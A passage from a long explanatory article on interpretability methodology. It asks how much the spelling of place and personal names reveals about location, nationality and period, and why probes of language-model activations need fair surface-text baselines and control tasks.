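Despite the identity, the averaged-embedding probe tests more than the string, because the network learned E from its training text. Suppose "Norway" and "Oslo" are each a single token and only "Norway" occurs in the probe's training names. The one-hot regression has no score for "Oslo". The embedding probe computes one from Oslo's row of E, and if the rows for the two words are similar, the score will be roughly right. The probe's 4,096 weights also have to produce about 32,000 token scores, so it can't set each score independently. What it learns about one token affects the scores of others that occur in similar contexts. Any advantage it has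 over one-hot features may therefore come from word associations.

One way to check this would be to shuffle the rows of E so that each token gets another token's vector. This would keep the number of features the same but remove the associations.

The embeddings contain little information about spelling. *Spelling-out is not Straightforward* (Hiraoka and Inui, 2025) reports tests of whether small neural networks can recover a token's letters from its embedding in four models. In the three models with large vocabularies, the networks recovered the first letter more than 80% of the time and later letters less and less often. Accuracy was much lower in Amber, whose vocabulary is about the size of Llama-2's. Hiraoka and Inui chose nonlinear networks because a linear classifier failed to extract the letters at all. A ridge probe on averaged embeddings can therefore make little use of the "ham"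 in Nottingham unless "ham" is a separate token, so character runs remain a useful second baseline.

Outside geography, *From Encoding to Generation* (2026) reports similar accuracy for the two kinds of predictor in a test with ten emotions, where chance is 10%. A probe on the initial token embeddings classified 54.5% of descriptions correctly, and a TF-IDF classifier 54.6%. The best probe on a later layer reached 63.6%, so most of its accuracy above chance was available from the words alone.

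### What makes the comparison fair

*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* counts a probe as evidence of information inside the model only to the extent that the probe beats the strongest text baseline. Weakening the baseline can easily inflate that margin.

Both predictors must be tested on the same items with the same metric, because some names are easier than others for every method. In Barenholtz's tests, the latitude R² of a Llama-2-7B probe was 0.89 on places with an entry in a set of Wikipedia-based vectors and 0.70 on places without one. If a baseline can process only some of the names, the probe should be scored on only those names too.

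The baseline and the probe also need the same split into training and test data, with every choice made on the training data. The baseline's choices include the list of tokens or character runs and their TF-IDF weights, which *Linguistic Features of Local Geometry in Language Models* (2026) recomputed within each training fold. The probe's choices include the layer, which Barenholtz selected using a fifth of the training names, since picking it by test score would favour the probe.

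The amount of training data also matters. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) measured a TF-IDF classifier for toxic text by its AUROC, the chance that it ranks a random toxic text above a random harmless one. The AUROC was 0.836 with 500 labelled texts and 0.904 with about 5,000. A baseline trained on fewer names than the probe will understate how well the strings alone predict the label.

The penalty search should be equally thorough for token counts and activations, because they are on different scales and the same λ can be mild for one and too strong for the other. Gurnee and Tegmark used cross-validation that predicted each training name from all the others, and Barenholtz used the same method with 29 values of λ from 0.01 to 100,000. If the best value is at either end of the range, the range is too narrow.

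Names that share a distinctive part, like those of schools containing "Brooklyn", raise a harder problem. Under a random split, both the probe and the baseline may learn about "Nottingham" from the castle and reuse it for the railway station. Tsatsos faced the same problem with a set of prompts that includes "How can I kill a Python process?" and "How can I kill a person?", and kept each type of safe prompt in the same fold as the unsafe prompts with the same alarming words. Under this split, the probes beat the best text classifier by 0.15 to 0.20 in AUROC. On a second set of prompts from other sources, the margin was between 0.03 and 0.20, so the margin depends on the dataset as well as on the network.

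Grouping place names by every shared word would not work, because "County" alone would put thousands of entries in one group. A researcher could instead group them only by rarer words. With a random split, a predictor's score includes the benefit of having "Nottingham" in both the training and test sets, while a grouped split leaves mainly general patterns such as the ending "ham".

The number of features can favour either side of a comparison. R² tends to rise with more features, and a Llama-2-7B activation has 4,096 numbers against 300 in a typical static word vector. Barenholtz therefore also reduced the activations to their 300 main directions of variation, which lowered the Llama-2 probes' R² by only 0.01 to 0.02. *Linguistic Features of Local Geometry in Language Models* instead limited its word baselines to 46 words to match its 46 linguistic measures. The linguistic measures outperformed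 the word baselines in 26 of 27 regression settings and all 27 classification settings, but the paper cautions that so small a baseline can't show that words are unimportant.

Matching the number of features is sensible when comparing two representations. But a baseline meant to measure how much can be predicted from the string alone should use as many features as help it, because any limit lowers its score and makes the network look better by comparison.

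### Why random labels don't catch spelling

Hewitt and Liang (2019) introduced a much-cited alternative to a surface baseline, the control task, in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. They studied probes that predict a word's part of speech from its activation in ELMo, a language model from 2018. Such a probe might memorise that "walk" is usually a verb. To measure how much a probe can memorise, Hewitt and Liang gave each distinct word a random tag and used it for every occurrence of that word. Grammar doesn't predict these tags, so a probe has to learn them word by word and can only guess on words that weren't in its training data.

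They defined selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task. A linear probe scored 97.2% on real tags and 71.2% on random ones, so its selectivity was 26.0 points. A probe with a hidden layer scored 97.3% on real tags but 92.8% on random ones, for a selectivity of only 4.5. Restricting the linear probe to ten dimensions lowered its control score to 64.0% and barely reduced its accuracy on the real task. ELMo's second layer gave slightly lower accuracy than the first (96.6% against 97.2%) but higher selectivity (31.4 against 26.0), perhaps because word identity is harder to read from that layer.

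*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) criticises control tasks because giving each word a fixed tag removes the ambiguity of real language and can make the task trivial. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports that control accuracy fell substantially when the activations came from a randomly initialised model, so the control score depends on the representation as well as the probe. Researchers still use control tasks, for instance in *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025).

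Most whole names occur only once in these datasets, so if the control task gave each name a random latitude, a probe could not predict the latitudes of test names. Assigning random latitudes to individual words would work better. If a probe learned an arbitrary latitude for "Nottingham" from Nottingham Castle and applied it to Nottingham railway station, the control task would show that the probe had memorised it.

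The control task would not catch the predictor in the worked example. Suppose Cognac, Aurillac, Birmingham and Nottingham had random latitudes of 12, 60, −5 and 31. Randomising the latitudes removes their correlation with spelling, so the endings would not help predict Bergerac's random latitude, and the predictor would fail the control task. It does well for Bergerac on the real latitudes, so it would count as selective, although it uses only "ac" and "ham". *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on the inner workings of models, presents high selectivity as a sign that a representation encodes the property. With place names, that conclusion doesn't follow until a surface baseline has failed on the same items.

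### A precedent from grammar

*Implications of Annotation Artifacts in Edge Probing Test Datasets* (Ray Choudhury and Kalra, 2023) used simple predictors to audit edge probing tests. Edge probing tests whether the activations for a word or phrase reveal a grammatical or semantic label, such as "person" for "Napoleon Bonaparte". Critics had pointed out that probes on a randomly initialised network often scored almost as well as probes on a trained one, which suggested that the probes were learning the task by themselves.

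Ray Choudhury and Kalra examined 17 datasets for 10 tasks. Their main baseline was a lookup that answers only if the test phrase also occurs in the training data and always has the same label there. They then removed the test items that this lookup could solve and scored the probes on the rest. They probed two language models, BERT (2018) and RoBERTa (2019), and copies of both with random weights. The table shows some of the results for linear probes on BERT.

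| Task and dataset | Solved by lookup | Relative drop after filtering, trained / random | Accuracy on remaining items, trained / random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech, OntoNotes | 98.1% | 15.5% / 71.9% | 81.6% / 17.4% |
| Named entities, CoNLL-2003 | 86.9% | 9.2% / 34.5% | 88.0% / 54.3% |
| Named entities, OntoNotes | 70.5% | 5.4% / 29.3% | 88.0% / 35.8% |
| Dependency prediction, Penn Treebank | 68.0% | 6.5% / 4.8% | 64.5% / 63.1% |
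| Relation classification, SemEval | 3.4% | 1.9% / 0.8% | 55.1% / 22.4% |

On the CoNLL names, the figures imply that the random network scored about 83% before filtering, against 97% for the trained one. Filtering out the easy items widened the gap from 14 points to 34. In 11 of the 17 datasets, filtering lowered the random network's score more than the trained one's. In most of the others, the lookup solved few items, but on dependency prediction it solved 68%, and filtering still hardly separated the two networks under a linear probe.

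Ray Choudhury and Kalra conclude that the near ties came largely from repetition in the datasets. A surface baseline can therefore support a claim about a trained network as well as undermine one, because it shows which items make the comparison informative.

The same filter would need two changes for places and dates. Whole names rarely repeat, so the lookup would have to use tokens or character runs. The error in a predicted latitude is a matter of degree, so a researcher would also have to choose a threshold, for example by removing every place that the baseline puts within 500 kilometres of its true position. Some of those places would be within the threshold by chance because they lie near the average of the training data, and a constant guess would have come as close.

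## How much does the spelling of a place name reveal about where the place is?

A predictor given only the string can place Bergerac in roughly the right part of France because people name places in the language they speak, and the names often outlast the language. Settlers reuse a few words for a farm, a village or a hill, and over the centuries these are shortened into prefixes and endings. Fize, Moncla and Martins (2021), in *Deep Learning for Toponym Resolution*, give two French examples. Many names in Brittany start with "tre-", from a Breton word for an inhabited place, and names ending in "-ac" occur almost only in the south-west. Both clues have exceptions, since Carnac is in Brittany and "tre-" is also common in Cornwall and Wales, whose Celtic languages are closely related to Breton.

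### Settlers, dialects and mapmakers

*Mapping Place Names* (Wichmann and Chevallier, 2025) maps the 817 place names in Britain and Ireland that end in "-ham" in the GeoNames database. The ending comes from a Germanic word for a homestead and began to appear in the fifth century. It is rare in Scotland, Wales and Ireland, so a British place with an unfamiliar name in "-ham" is very probably in England. The ending is much less useful for locating a place within England, because such names occur both inside and outside the Danelaw, the part of northern and eastern England that Scandinavians settled.

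Place-name endings can survive a change of language. Slavic-speaking groups moved into what is now eastern Germany from the sixth century onwards, and their descendants mostly switched to German, but names ending in "-itz", "-ow" and "-in" are still characteristic of the area. Later sound changes can make an ending more local than it was. The Slavic suffix that became "-ow" in the north usually became "-au" or "-a" further south, so "-ow" now points to the northern part of the old Slavic territory. Similarly, the French names Aurillac and Orly both go back to the Latin Aureliacum, the estate of an Aurelius, but the ending became "-ac" in the south and "-y" around Paris.

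Newcomers and governments also replace names. Wichmann and Chevallier mention the hundreds of German names that Czechoslovakia changed to Czech ones after 1945, and the Arabic names that Israel replaced with Hebrew ones between 1949 and 1960. In both countries the new name was often a translation of the old one, so its spelling no longer gave a clue to the earlier language.

A search for letters also picks up names that match by accident. The "-itz" in Titz, near the Dutch border, is probably not Slavic. Wichmann and Chevallier searched Central America for "-agua" and similar endings, which one scholar had linked to a vanished people, and found 477 names. Only 181 remained after they removed Spanish words such as "antigua" (ancient) and "yegua" (mare). A regression on character runs does not remove such matches. It gives "-itz" one score for all of Germany, and only longer runs or other letters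 in the name can correct that score.

When a name comes from a language with another script, its Latin spelling also reflects who transcribed it. The Arabic word for a valley or riverbed is usually "Oued" on maps of Algeria and Morocco, where the French drew up the spellings, and "Wadi" in Egypt and Jordan. Chinese names in the official pinyin system have many more "x", "q" and "zh" than English ones. *Terms Prevailing in Composition*, a nineteenth-century list of common elements in Asian place names, notes that Europeans often spelt the Indian word "nagar" (town) as "nagger". That variation has largely gone, and the *India Toponymic Factfile* by PCGN, the committee that advises the British government on foreign place names, adopts the Roman spellings in official Indian sources. When a country standardises its own romanisation like this, the convention helps identify the country.

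### Telling countries apart

*A Stochastic Analysis of the Linguistic Provenance of English Place Names* (Dalvean, 2023) measures how distinctive English names are by comparing 18,799 of them with 84,687 names from Scotland, Wales, Ireland, six countries in continental Europe and Ancient Rome. Dalvean described each name by 263 numbers, most of which record the letters it contains and the letters in its first four and last four positions. A random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, learned to separate English names from those of one other country at a time.

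Eight of the ten names ranked most typically English end in "-ton", including the top one, Harlington, even though Dalvean supplied no list of endings. Anna ranked as the least English. Accuracy in telling English names from others averaged 92%, ranging from 82% against Scottish names to 98% against Roman ones.

Some of these figures are inflated because the English names outnumber most of the others. Always answering "England" would also score 82% on the Scottish comparison, and the forest recognised only 65% of the Scottish names as Scottish. The French and Swedish comparisons are better evidence because the two groups in each are about the same size. The forest scored 91% and 94% on them, while always naming the larger group would score 51% and 53%.

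Dalvean stripped the accents, which makes the task harder than for a baseline that keeps them. But the study also excluded multi-word names and names that occur in two of the countries, and a probing dataset contains many of both.

Spelling also weakly reflects older patterns of settlement within England. Dalvean scored place names from 0 to 1 on how English, rather than Scandinavian, they look. The 6,485 names of Old English origin averaged 0.91, and the 494 of Old Norse origin averaged 0.81. With samples this large, the difference is too big to be chance, but it is probably too small to classify individual names reliably.

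In *Crowdsourcing the Character of a Place*, Adams and McKenzie (2018) ran a test closer to what a surface baseline has to do. Their classifiers had to pick a place's country out of 39 from a single name, using 100,000 names per country from GeoNames' lists of alternative names. One was a convolutional network, which slides small pattern detectors along the string. It read the names as raw bytes so it could handle any script, and it picked the right country for 70.2% of the test names, compared with 2.6% by chance. Classifiers that used whole words got only about 50% right, since most words in place names are too rare to learn from.

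On 98 first-level regions, such as American states, the network's accuracy fell to 29.3%, and the word-based classifiers scored between 21% and 25%. Chance is about 1%, so the names still carried a lot of information about the region. But each region belongs to one country, and the figures don't show how much of the accuracy came from recognising that country's language.

The 70% would not carry over directly to the English-language place names that researchers use for probing. Alternative names come in many scripts, and a name in Thai letters most likely belongs to a place in Thailand. One place can also have several nearly identical names, which a random split may divide between the training and test sets. But the lists also include foreign names, such as a Russian spelling of a French town, and these would mislead a classifier that relies on language.

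### A map of probabilities for Switzerland

How a spelling becomes more or less likely from one place to another is easiest to see in a small country with several languages. The blog post *Modeling Swiss Toponyms with NLP* describes a neural network that its author trained on about 33,500 names of Swiss towns, hamlets and neighbourhoods. Given a pair of coordinates, the network estimates the probability of each possible first letter, then of each second letter given the first, and so on up to 16 characters. Multiplying these gives the probability of a whole name at that location:

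P(name | location) = P(x₁ | location) × P(x₂ | location, x₁) × … × P(x₁₆ | location, x₁, …, x₁₅)

Bayes' theorem turns this round. If each of Switzerland's 2,324 municipalities is equally likely before anyone sees the name, then

P(location i | name) = P(name | location i) / Σⱼ P(name | location j)

where the sum runs over all the municipalities.

The post tries this on two invented names, "Zwinglikon" and "Zwingligen", which differ only in their last three letters. Suppose, with made-up figures, that there are only two candidate locations, one near Zürich and one near Bern, and that "zwingli" is equally likely at both. After those letters, "kon" has a probability of 6% near Zürich and 0.5% near Bern, while "gen" has 3% and 9%. The probability that the place is near Zürich is then 6/6.5, or 92%, for Zwinglikon and 3/12, or 25%, for Zwingligen. The trained network's maps for the two names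 differ in the same way, with Zwinglikon somewhere between Schaffhausen, St. Gallen and Zürich, and Zwingligen closer to Bern.

The model's probabilities must sum to one across the Swiss municipalities, so it cannot classify a name as non-Swiss. It places "Milano" at the southern tip of Italian-speaking Ticino and "Marseille" in the French-speaking Lower Valais, more than 300 kilometres from the actual city. Both placements fit the language of the name, but the spelling doesn't reveal where the city is.

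The author also measured how much the distribution of names changes from each municipality to its neighbours. The largest changes follow the border between German and French almost exactly, and a less distinct border separates Ticino and trilingual Graubünden from the German-speaking cantons. Endings such as "-ikon" and "-igen" vary within German-speaking Switzerland, but no comparable border appears there. The maps illustrate how spelling can indicate location, but the post gives no score for how accurately it does so.

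### Six countries, with a second name as context

Fize and colleagues did measure accuracy within countries. They wanted to turn names in old documents, tables and captions into coordinates without looking them up in a list, and they gave their network two names at a time: the one to locate and another from the same context. "Paris" next to "Dallas" should come out in Texas, and "Paris" next to "Lyon" in France. The method has four steps:

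1. Cut both names into overlapping runs of four characters, so that "Paris" becomes "Pari" and "aris", and replace each run with a vector learned from a large collection of place names.
2. Pass the vectors through a bidirectional LSTM, a network that processes a sequence from both ends and carries information along it.
3. Feed the result to two small networks, one for latitude and one for longitude.
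4. Adjust all the weights to reduce the great-circle distance, which is the shortest distance over the earth's surface between the predicted and the true position.

With latitudes φ and φ′, longitudes ψ and ψ′, and the earth's radius r, that distance is

d = 2r · arcsin √( sin²((φ′ − φ)/2) + cos φ · cos φ′ · sin²((ψ′ − ψ)/2) )

A ridge probe minimises squared errors in degrees, so it gives a one-degree error in longitude the same weight everywhere, even though a degree of longitude spans 111 kilometres at the equator and only about 56 at 60° north.

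Fize and colleagues trained separate models for six countries. They paired the names of two places if one place's Wikipedia article linked to the other's, if the places were close together in GeoNames, or if one was a region containing the other. All the test pairs came from Wikipedia links. They counted a prediction as correct if it fell within 161 kilometres (100 miles) of the true position.

The table gives their results with up to four pairs sampled per place. The area column is a simple calculation of the largest share of each country that a circle with a radius of 161 kilometres could cover.

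| Country | Accuracy within 161 km | Share of the country within such a circle | Places per name in GeoNames |
|---|---|---|---|
| Great Britain | 0.96 | 35% | 1.25 |
| France | 0.91 | 15% | 1.46 |
| Japan | 0.88 | 22% | 1.29 |
| Nigeria | 0.78 | 9% | 1.29 |
| United States | 0.67 | 1% | 1.64 |
| Argentina | 0.58 | 3% | 1.41 |

Sampling up to 50 pairs per place raised Argentina to 0.77, Nigeria to 0.87 and Great Britain to 0.98. The ranking of the countries follows their size quite closely. Always guessing a point in the Midlands would get many British places right, so 0.96 in Britain may be less of an achievement than 0.67 in the United States. The American model did worst among the countries with plenty of data. It worked well around New York, Philadelphia and Chicago but badly in the West and South, where Fize and colleagues had data on fewer places. They considered shared names as a cause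 but thought the difference from France was too small to settle the question.

None of these figures measures what one name's spelling reveals. Places that link to each other on Wikipedia are often close together, so a network could return the position of the second name, without using the name it has to locate, and still be within 161 kilometres much of the time. Fize and colleagues don't report a run without the second name, which would have shown how much that name contributed. They also split the data by pairs, so a name in the test set has usually occurred in training with a different partner, and the network may have memorised its position.

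Two further results fit that suspicion. For France, accuracy within 100 kilometres was 0.32 with runs of two characters, 0.66 with three, 0.87 with four and 0.89 with five or six. An ending like "-ac" needs only two, so the gain from longer runs may come from recognising particular names. If so, whole words should also have worked, but they scored 0.08, perhaps because most are too rare to get useful vectors. The French model also did much worse on texts that other researchers had annotated, scoring 0.36 on one collection and 0.28 on another. On records from the American Civil War, the American model scored 0.11, where an earlier method had reached 0.93. Only the British model did well throughout, with scores between 0.80 and 1.00.

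A method called Bhugol comes closer to locating a place from its name alone. For an unlisted name, one version finds listed names with the same prefix or ending, groups them by location, and returns the centre of the most representative group. Other versions also use places that occur with the name in news articles. *A Spatially-Aware Data-Driven Approach to Automatically Geocoding Non-Gazetteer Place Names*, which introduced Bhugol, tested it on the United States and India and found that it beat well-known geocoders. Fernando, Ranathunga and colleagues (2026), in *Georeferencing Non-Gazetteered Place Names using Biological Specimen Records*, point out that Bhugol depends heavily on the region and that even its best version often has a mean error above 100 kilometres.

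Fernando and colleagues had a similar problem with unlisted New Zealand names on old plant labels. Instead of spelling, they used phrases such as "south of Cabstand" together with the coordinates where collectors had found the plants. For names whose position they could check, the median error was 1.4 kilometres. They had far more information than Bhugol does, since each label came with coordinates, but the gap in accuracy suggests how coarse a clue a name's ending is.

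### Borrowed, generic and shared names

Settlers took place names with them, so a name with spelling typical of one language may belong to a place far from that language's homeland. For example, no spelling rule could distinguish Paris, Texas, from Paris, France.

Horde-Vo, Duckham and He (2026), in *Do We Still Need Gazetteers in the Era of LLMs?*, tested text encoders, which are language models that turn a passage into a vector. The encoders had to match a place mentioned in an article to the right entry in a list, with 50 words of the article as context. Even one of the better encoders matched places in parts of the United States to the correct country less than 50% of the time. Horde-Vo and colleagues suspect that the many repeated European names led to the errors, though they did not isolate the cause. Similar spellings can also mislead an encoder directly. When the researchers used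 one to search for descriptions of Australia, the ten closest matches included Austria.

Generic names reveal almost nothing about where a place is. "City Hall" shows that the name is in English, and "Opera House" shows little more. Horde-Vo and colleagues use "Opera House" to illustrate how matching names by spelling can pick out the Royal Opera House in London when the text is about New South Wales.

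They also found that 8,745 of the 51,249 names in their list (17.1%) belong to more than one place. In the United States, 1,779 of 3,200 names (55.6%) recur within the country. The next highest shares among the ten countries they tabulate are 20.8% in the Philippines and 19.2% in Romania. The list covers seas, countries and administrative units down to the second level, which in the United States is the county, so the American figure mostly reflects county names like Washington and Dallas. Names of towns, buildings and rivers may be shared at different rates. Across all of GeoNames, as the table shows, American names are shared only somewhat more often than French ones.

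A predictor that uses only the spelling of a name has to give the same answer for every place with that name. A regression that minimises squared error predicts the average of their coordinates. If Portland, Oregon and Portland, Maine were both in the training data, its best prediction for "Portland" would be about 44.6° north and 96.5° west, near the border between Minnesota and South Dakota and more than 2,000 kilometres from either city. Gurnee and Tegmark avoided this problem for both their probe and any baseline by dropping most of the duplicate names.

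How much a place name's spelling narrows down its location depends on how many countries use the language. A Polish or Japanese spelling nearly always identifies the country, while an English one could come from Britain, Ireland, North America or Australia, and a Spanish one from most of Latin America. For places across the whole world, a predictor given only the country can explain over 95% of the variance in latitude and longitude.

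Within a country, spelling helps locate a place where different peoples settled different regions and their names survived. This happened in France, Switzerland, eastern Germany and parts of the United States. Choctaw names such as Buttahatchee and Tallahoma, for example, point to Alabama and Mississippi. But English-speaking settlers used much the same names from Maine to Oregon within about two centuries, so the spelling of most American names probably identifies the country but not the state, unless the name includes the state.

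## What does a person's name reveal about origin and period?

A personal name is a less reliable guide to where someone lives than an old village's name is to where the village lies, because people keep their names when they emigrate and parents can pick a name from any language. It still narrows the possibilities, because families pass down surnames in the spelling of the language they arose in. Gurnee and Tegmark labelled their historical figures with a year of death, not a country, but a name's origin is also evidence about the year, since a typically Roman name points to a period as well as a place.

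### Ninety-nine nationalities

Inoshita compared spelling classifiers with a language model using 75,345 romanised names from 99 nationalities. Inoshita trained the classifiers on 60,277 of the names and tested them on 7,534, then gave the same test names to GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2025, with six kinds of prompt. For each task, the table gives the accuracy of the linear classifier on character sequences and of GPT-4.1-mini with its best prompt.

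| Task | Character runs | Best GPT-4.1-mini prompt | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99 nationalities | 48.1% | 77.6% | 29.5 |
| 14 regions | 68.2% | 75.1% | 6.9 |
| 6 continents | 76.7% | 85.4% | 8.7 |

Random guessing would get about 1% of the nationalities right, so much can be inferred from the letters alone. They work best for coarse distinctions, because an ending such as "-ović" or "-ez" identifies a group of related languages or a single widespread one, which is often enough to pick a region. Telling a Belarusian from a Ukrainian, or an Argentine from a Uruguayan, takes finer knowledge, and GPT-4.1-mini had its largest lead on such distinctions. Languages also cross regional boundaries, which limits any spelling classifier. Another of Inoshita's models, XLM-RoBERTa, often mistook Peruvians and Ecuadorians for Mexicans, and Brazilians for Portuguese.

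But part of the narrowing comes from how Inoshita asked the question. With the plainest prompt, GPT-4.1-mini named the right nationality for 75.9% of people but the right region for only 71.5%, even though nationality determines region. When Inoshita converted the model's nationality answers into regions, 86.2% were right. That is 18 points above the character runs, so the gap shrinks at the region level, but much less than the table suggests.

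Inoshita also concludes that GPT-4.1-mini's mistakes tend to be near misses within the right region, but the 86.2% doesn't support this because it includes everyone whose nationality the model got right. Of GPT-4.1-mini's 1,831 wrong answers, 788 (43%) were in the right region, compared with 41% for XLM-RoBERTa. The most common near miss was calling an English person British, which is hardly a mistake.

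### Naming customs or remembered people?

GPT-4.1-mini may use the Slavic patronymic suffix "-ovich" as a cue, or its training data may have included text about the person. The second explanation is plausible for many of the names because they come from Wikipedia.

Inoshita (2026), in *Who Does This Name Remind You of?*, predicted nationality from a name by having GPT-4.1-mini recall real people with the same or a very similar name. One prompt asked for up to four people such as politicians and scientists, and another asked for up to four athletes and entertainers. The most frequent nationality among them became the answer. When the model recalled nobody, as happened for 17–18% of names, it answered directly. Accuracy rose to 81.7% for nationalities, 85.7% for regions and 91.3% for continents. In a separate comparison, leaving out the recall step lowered nationality accuracy from 81.4% to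 75.0%.

In some cases, recall clearly overrode the spelling of the name. When the model checked its own first answer instead of recalling anyone, it identified Carina Damm as German and Santokh Singh Matharu as Indian. With recall, it correctly identified Damm as Brazilian and Matharu as Kenyan. Recall could also mislead the model, which identified Guillermo Cerda, a Mexican, as Chilean, presumably because it recalled Chileans with similar names.

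Inoshita does not report how often the recalled person was the one in the test set. If the model was given the name "Carina Damm" and recalled that same person, it retrieved a fact about her instead of inferring anything from the name. The drop of 6.4 points also does not measure how much of the model's ordinary accuracy comes from memory, because a model can use what it learned about Damm in training without first listing her.

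Private citizens make a cleaner test because a model is unlikely to have read about them. In *Enriching Datasets with Demographics through Large Language Models*, AlNuaimi, Marti and colleagues (2024) gave 12 models the names of 100,000 Florida voters. GPT-4o correctly identified self-reported race, from five groups, for 84% of the voters. Always answering "White" would have scored 63%. In *Large Language Models Naively Recover Ethnicity from Individual Records*, Dasanaike (2026) tested newer models on balanced samples of voters from Florida and North Carolina, with accuracy of up to 84.7%. A standard method that combines surname statistics with the voter's address got 68.2%. Language models also identified the correct religious sect for 64.3% of registered voters in Lebanon. These results must come mostly from naming customs.

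But the Florida test also shows how much spelling alone can reveal when the people aren't famous. An earlier neural network that read only the characters of the names, and was trained on labelled Florida voters, had reached 81%, three points below GPT-4o. The gap in Inoshita's comparison was 30 points. Five racial groups are a coarse division, so the Florida gap may be small for the same reason as the gaps for regions and continents. It would also be small if much of the 30-point gap came from remembering people on Wikipedia. Deciding between these explanations would take a dataset of private individuals labelled with all 99 nationalities.

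AlNuaimi and colleagues found traces of memorisation on Wikipedia names. One model gave the exact birth date of Sho Yano, an American with a Japanese name. They think such memorisation is limited, because the predicted nationality differed from the predicted country of origin for only 0.8% of people. But that figure can only reveal memorisation of emigrants and their descendants, so a model could memorise the biography of every Frenchman born in France without raising it.

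### French actors with Italian names

Poerner, Waltinger and Schütze (2019) had raised the same doubt about the 2018 model BERT in *E-BERT*. Researchers were then testing BERT's factual knowledge with LAMA, a benchmark of sentences with a missing word. Asked for the native language of the actor Jean Marais, BERT correctly filled in "French". For Daniel Ceccaldi, a French actor with an Italian-sounding name, it filled in "Italian". It answered "Spanish" for Sylvia Lopez and "English" for Annick Alane, though both were French-speaking actors. Since Jean is a typical French name, the correct answer for Marais is no evidence that BERT knew anything about him.

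Poerner and colleagues built a harder version of the benchmark, LAMA-UHN (for "unhelpful names"), with two filters:

1. Delete every question whose answer is part of the name, such as who makes the Fiat Multipla. This removed 12% of all questions and 81% of those about manufacturers.
2. For questions about people's languages, nationality and places of birth and death, split the name into its parts and ask BERT in which language (or country or city) each part is a common name. Delete the question if the correct answer is among BERT's top three for any part.

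Averaged over all question types, BERT's score fell from 29.2% to 22.3% after the first filter and to 20.2% after both. The table shows the question types that the second filter affected. The facts come from two collections, T-REx and Google-RE. For the last column, Poerner and colleagues replaced the name with a vector for the person, learned from Wikipedia and converted into a form BERT could read.

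| Question | Removed by both filters | BERT given the name, before / after | BERT given a person vector, before / after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language used (T-REx) | 63% | 65.0% / 37.7% | 54.0% / 42.9% |
| Native language (T-REx) | 58% | 72.2% / 45.8% | 85.8% / 81.9% |
| Nationality (T-REx) | 56% | 0.0% / 0.0% | 0.0% / 0.0% |
| Place of death (T-REx) | 31% | 27.9% / 15.5% | 29.7% / 21.5% |
| Place of birth (T-REx) | 23% | 21.1% / 9.8% | 26.4% / 20.3% |
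| Place of birth (Google-RE) | 17% | 14.9% / 5.9% | 16.2% / 9.4% |
| Place of death (Google-RE) | 14% | 13.1% / 6.6% | 12.8% / 7.5% |

The row for native language is the best evidence of guessing from names. After filtering, BERT lost 26 points when it worked from the name, but only 4 when it had the person vector. For places of birth and death, the vector version lost at least about half as much as the original, although it never received the name. The filter must therefore also have removed questions that were easy for some other reason. Perhaps these questions had common answers, since a large city is more likely to be among BERT's top three guesses.

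Cao, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledgeable or Educated Guess?*, showed how much BERT relied on common answers. They wrote a new set of questions on the same 41 relations, with each answer occurring equally often. The larger version of BERT dropped from 30.4% on the original questions to 16.5% on the new ones. The five answers it gave most often to each type of question still made up 52% of its predictions, although the five most common correct answers covered only 8% of the questions. Wording also affected the scores. BERT scored zero for nationality because the question used the phrase "is a … citizen", which grammatically takes "Japanese", while the answer key has "Japan". It scored 43.6% when Cao and colleagues used "returned to" instead.

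Newer models encode far more facts about individuals, but they can still rely on a name's spelling. GPT-4.1-mini's "German" for Carina Damm is the same mistake as BERT's "Italian" for Ceccaldi. Both names are conflict items, whose spelling points to the wrong answer. Neither Inoshita nor AlNuaimi and colleagues report results on LAMA-UHN, so their scores don't show how much the reliance on spelling has declined since BERT.

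### Clues to period

Names reveal much less about dates, usually giving only a hint of the era. BERT answered 1.6% of LAMA's date-of-birth questions correctly, though dates are harder to predict than languages because there are many more possible answers.

Regnal numbers and titles such as "of Castile" are the most visible hints in the names of the historical figures. The numbers are of little use to a bag-of-tokens predictor, because it gives "XIII" the same score in Ptolemy XIII (died 47 BC), Louis XIII (died 1643) and Pope Leo XIII (died 1903). The word "of" is a clue partly because English reference works usually translate the particle in medieval names, such as Hildegard of Bingen, but leave it untranslated in modern ones, such as Otto von Bismarck.

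A name with a Latin ending may come from either of two periods. Many names in "-us" belong to ancient Romans, but scholars of the fifteenth to seventeenth centuries, such as Copernicus, also Latinised their surnames.

Fashions in given names can change quickly or very slowly. *Long-Term Trends in Given Name Frequencies in England and Wales* reports that 17.6% of London men born around 1260 were called John, compared with 24.4% of those born around 1510. The name is only 1.4 times as common in the later group, so it hardly helps to tell the two apart. The top names for about 1120 include "Willelm" and "Ricard", whose spelling would be a better clue, but modern reference works usually change them to William and Richard.

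Twentieth-century American names have much narrower peaks. *The Simmel effect and babies names* (2012) reports that the number of babies named Linda rose from 52,000 in 1946 to more than 99,000 in 1947, and attributes the rise to the popular song "Linda". Lisa peaked in 1965 and Jennifer in 1972. These peaks are of little use for Gurnee and Tegmark's historical figures, because a Linda born in 1947 would have turned 53 in 2000, when the dataset ends.

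### From nationality to year of death

A name's origin can predict a date even if nothing in the name changes over time, as long as the dataset covers different countries in different centuries. A reference work in English is likely to have many Romans among the people who died around AD 100 and many Americans among those who died around 1950. A predictor that classifies a name as Roman can then output the average year of death of the Romans in its training data.

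How well this works depends on how far apart the national averages lie. If nationality k makes up a share wₖ of the dataset and its members died in year μₖ on average, then knowing everyone's nationality gives

R² = Σ wₖ(μₖ − μ)² / σ²

where μ is the mean year of death in the whole dataset and σ² its variance. Take an invented dataset in which 20% are Romans who died around AD 100, 40% are English people who died around 1500, and 40% are Americans who died around 1900. Let the standard deviations within the three groups be 200, 300 and 70 years. The overall mean is 1380 and R² comes to 0.91. English and American names look much alike, so suppose that the predictor can't separate them and gives both groups their joint average of 1700. R² is still 0.84, because most of the variance lies between the Romans and everyone else. If every century had the same mix of nationalities, the averages would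 coincide and R² would be zero.

Coarse sorting also works for the real historical figures. Barenholtz calculated that 99.6% of the variance in their years of death lies between centuries, so a predictor that identifies only the right century would score almost perfectly. Barenholtz did not test nationality by itself, and its share of the variance has not been measured. A nationality classifier would also need classes for Romans, Byzantines and other peoples that no longer exist as nationalities, which a list of modern names would not supply.

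### How accurately can anyone date a person from a name?

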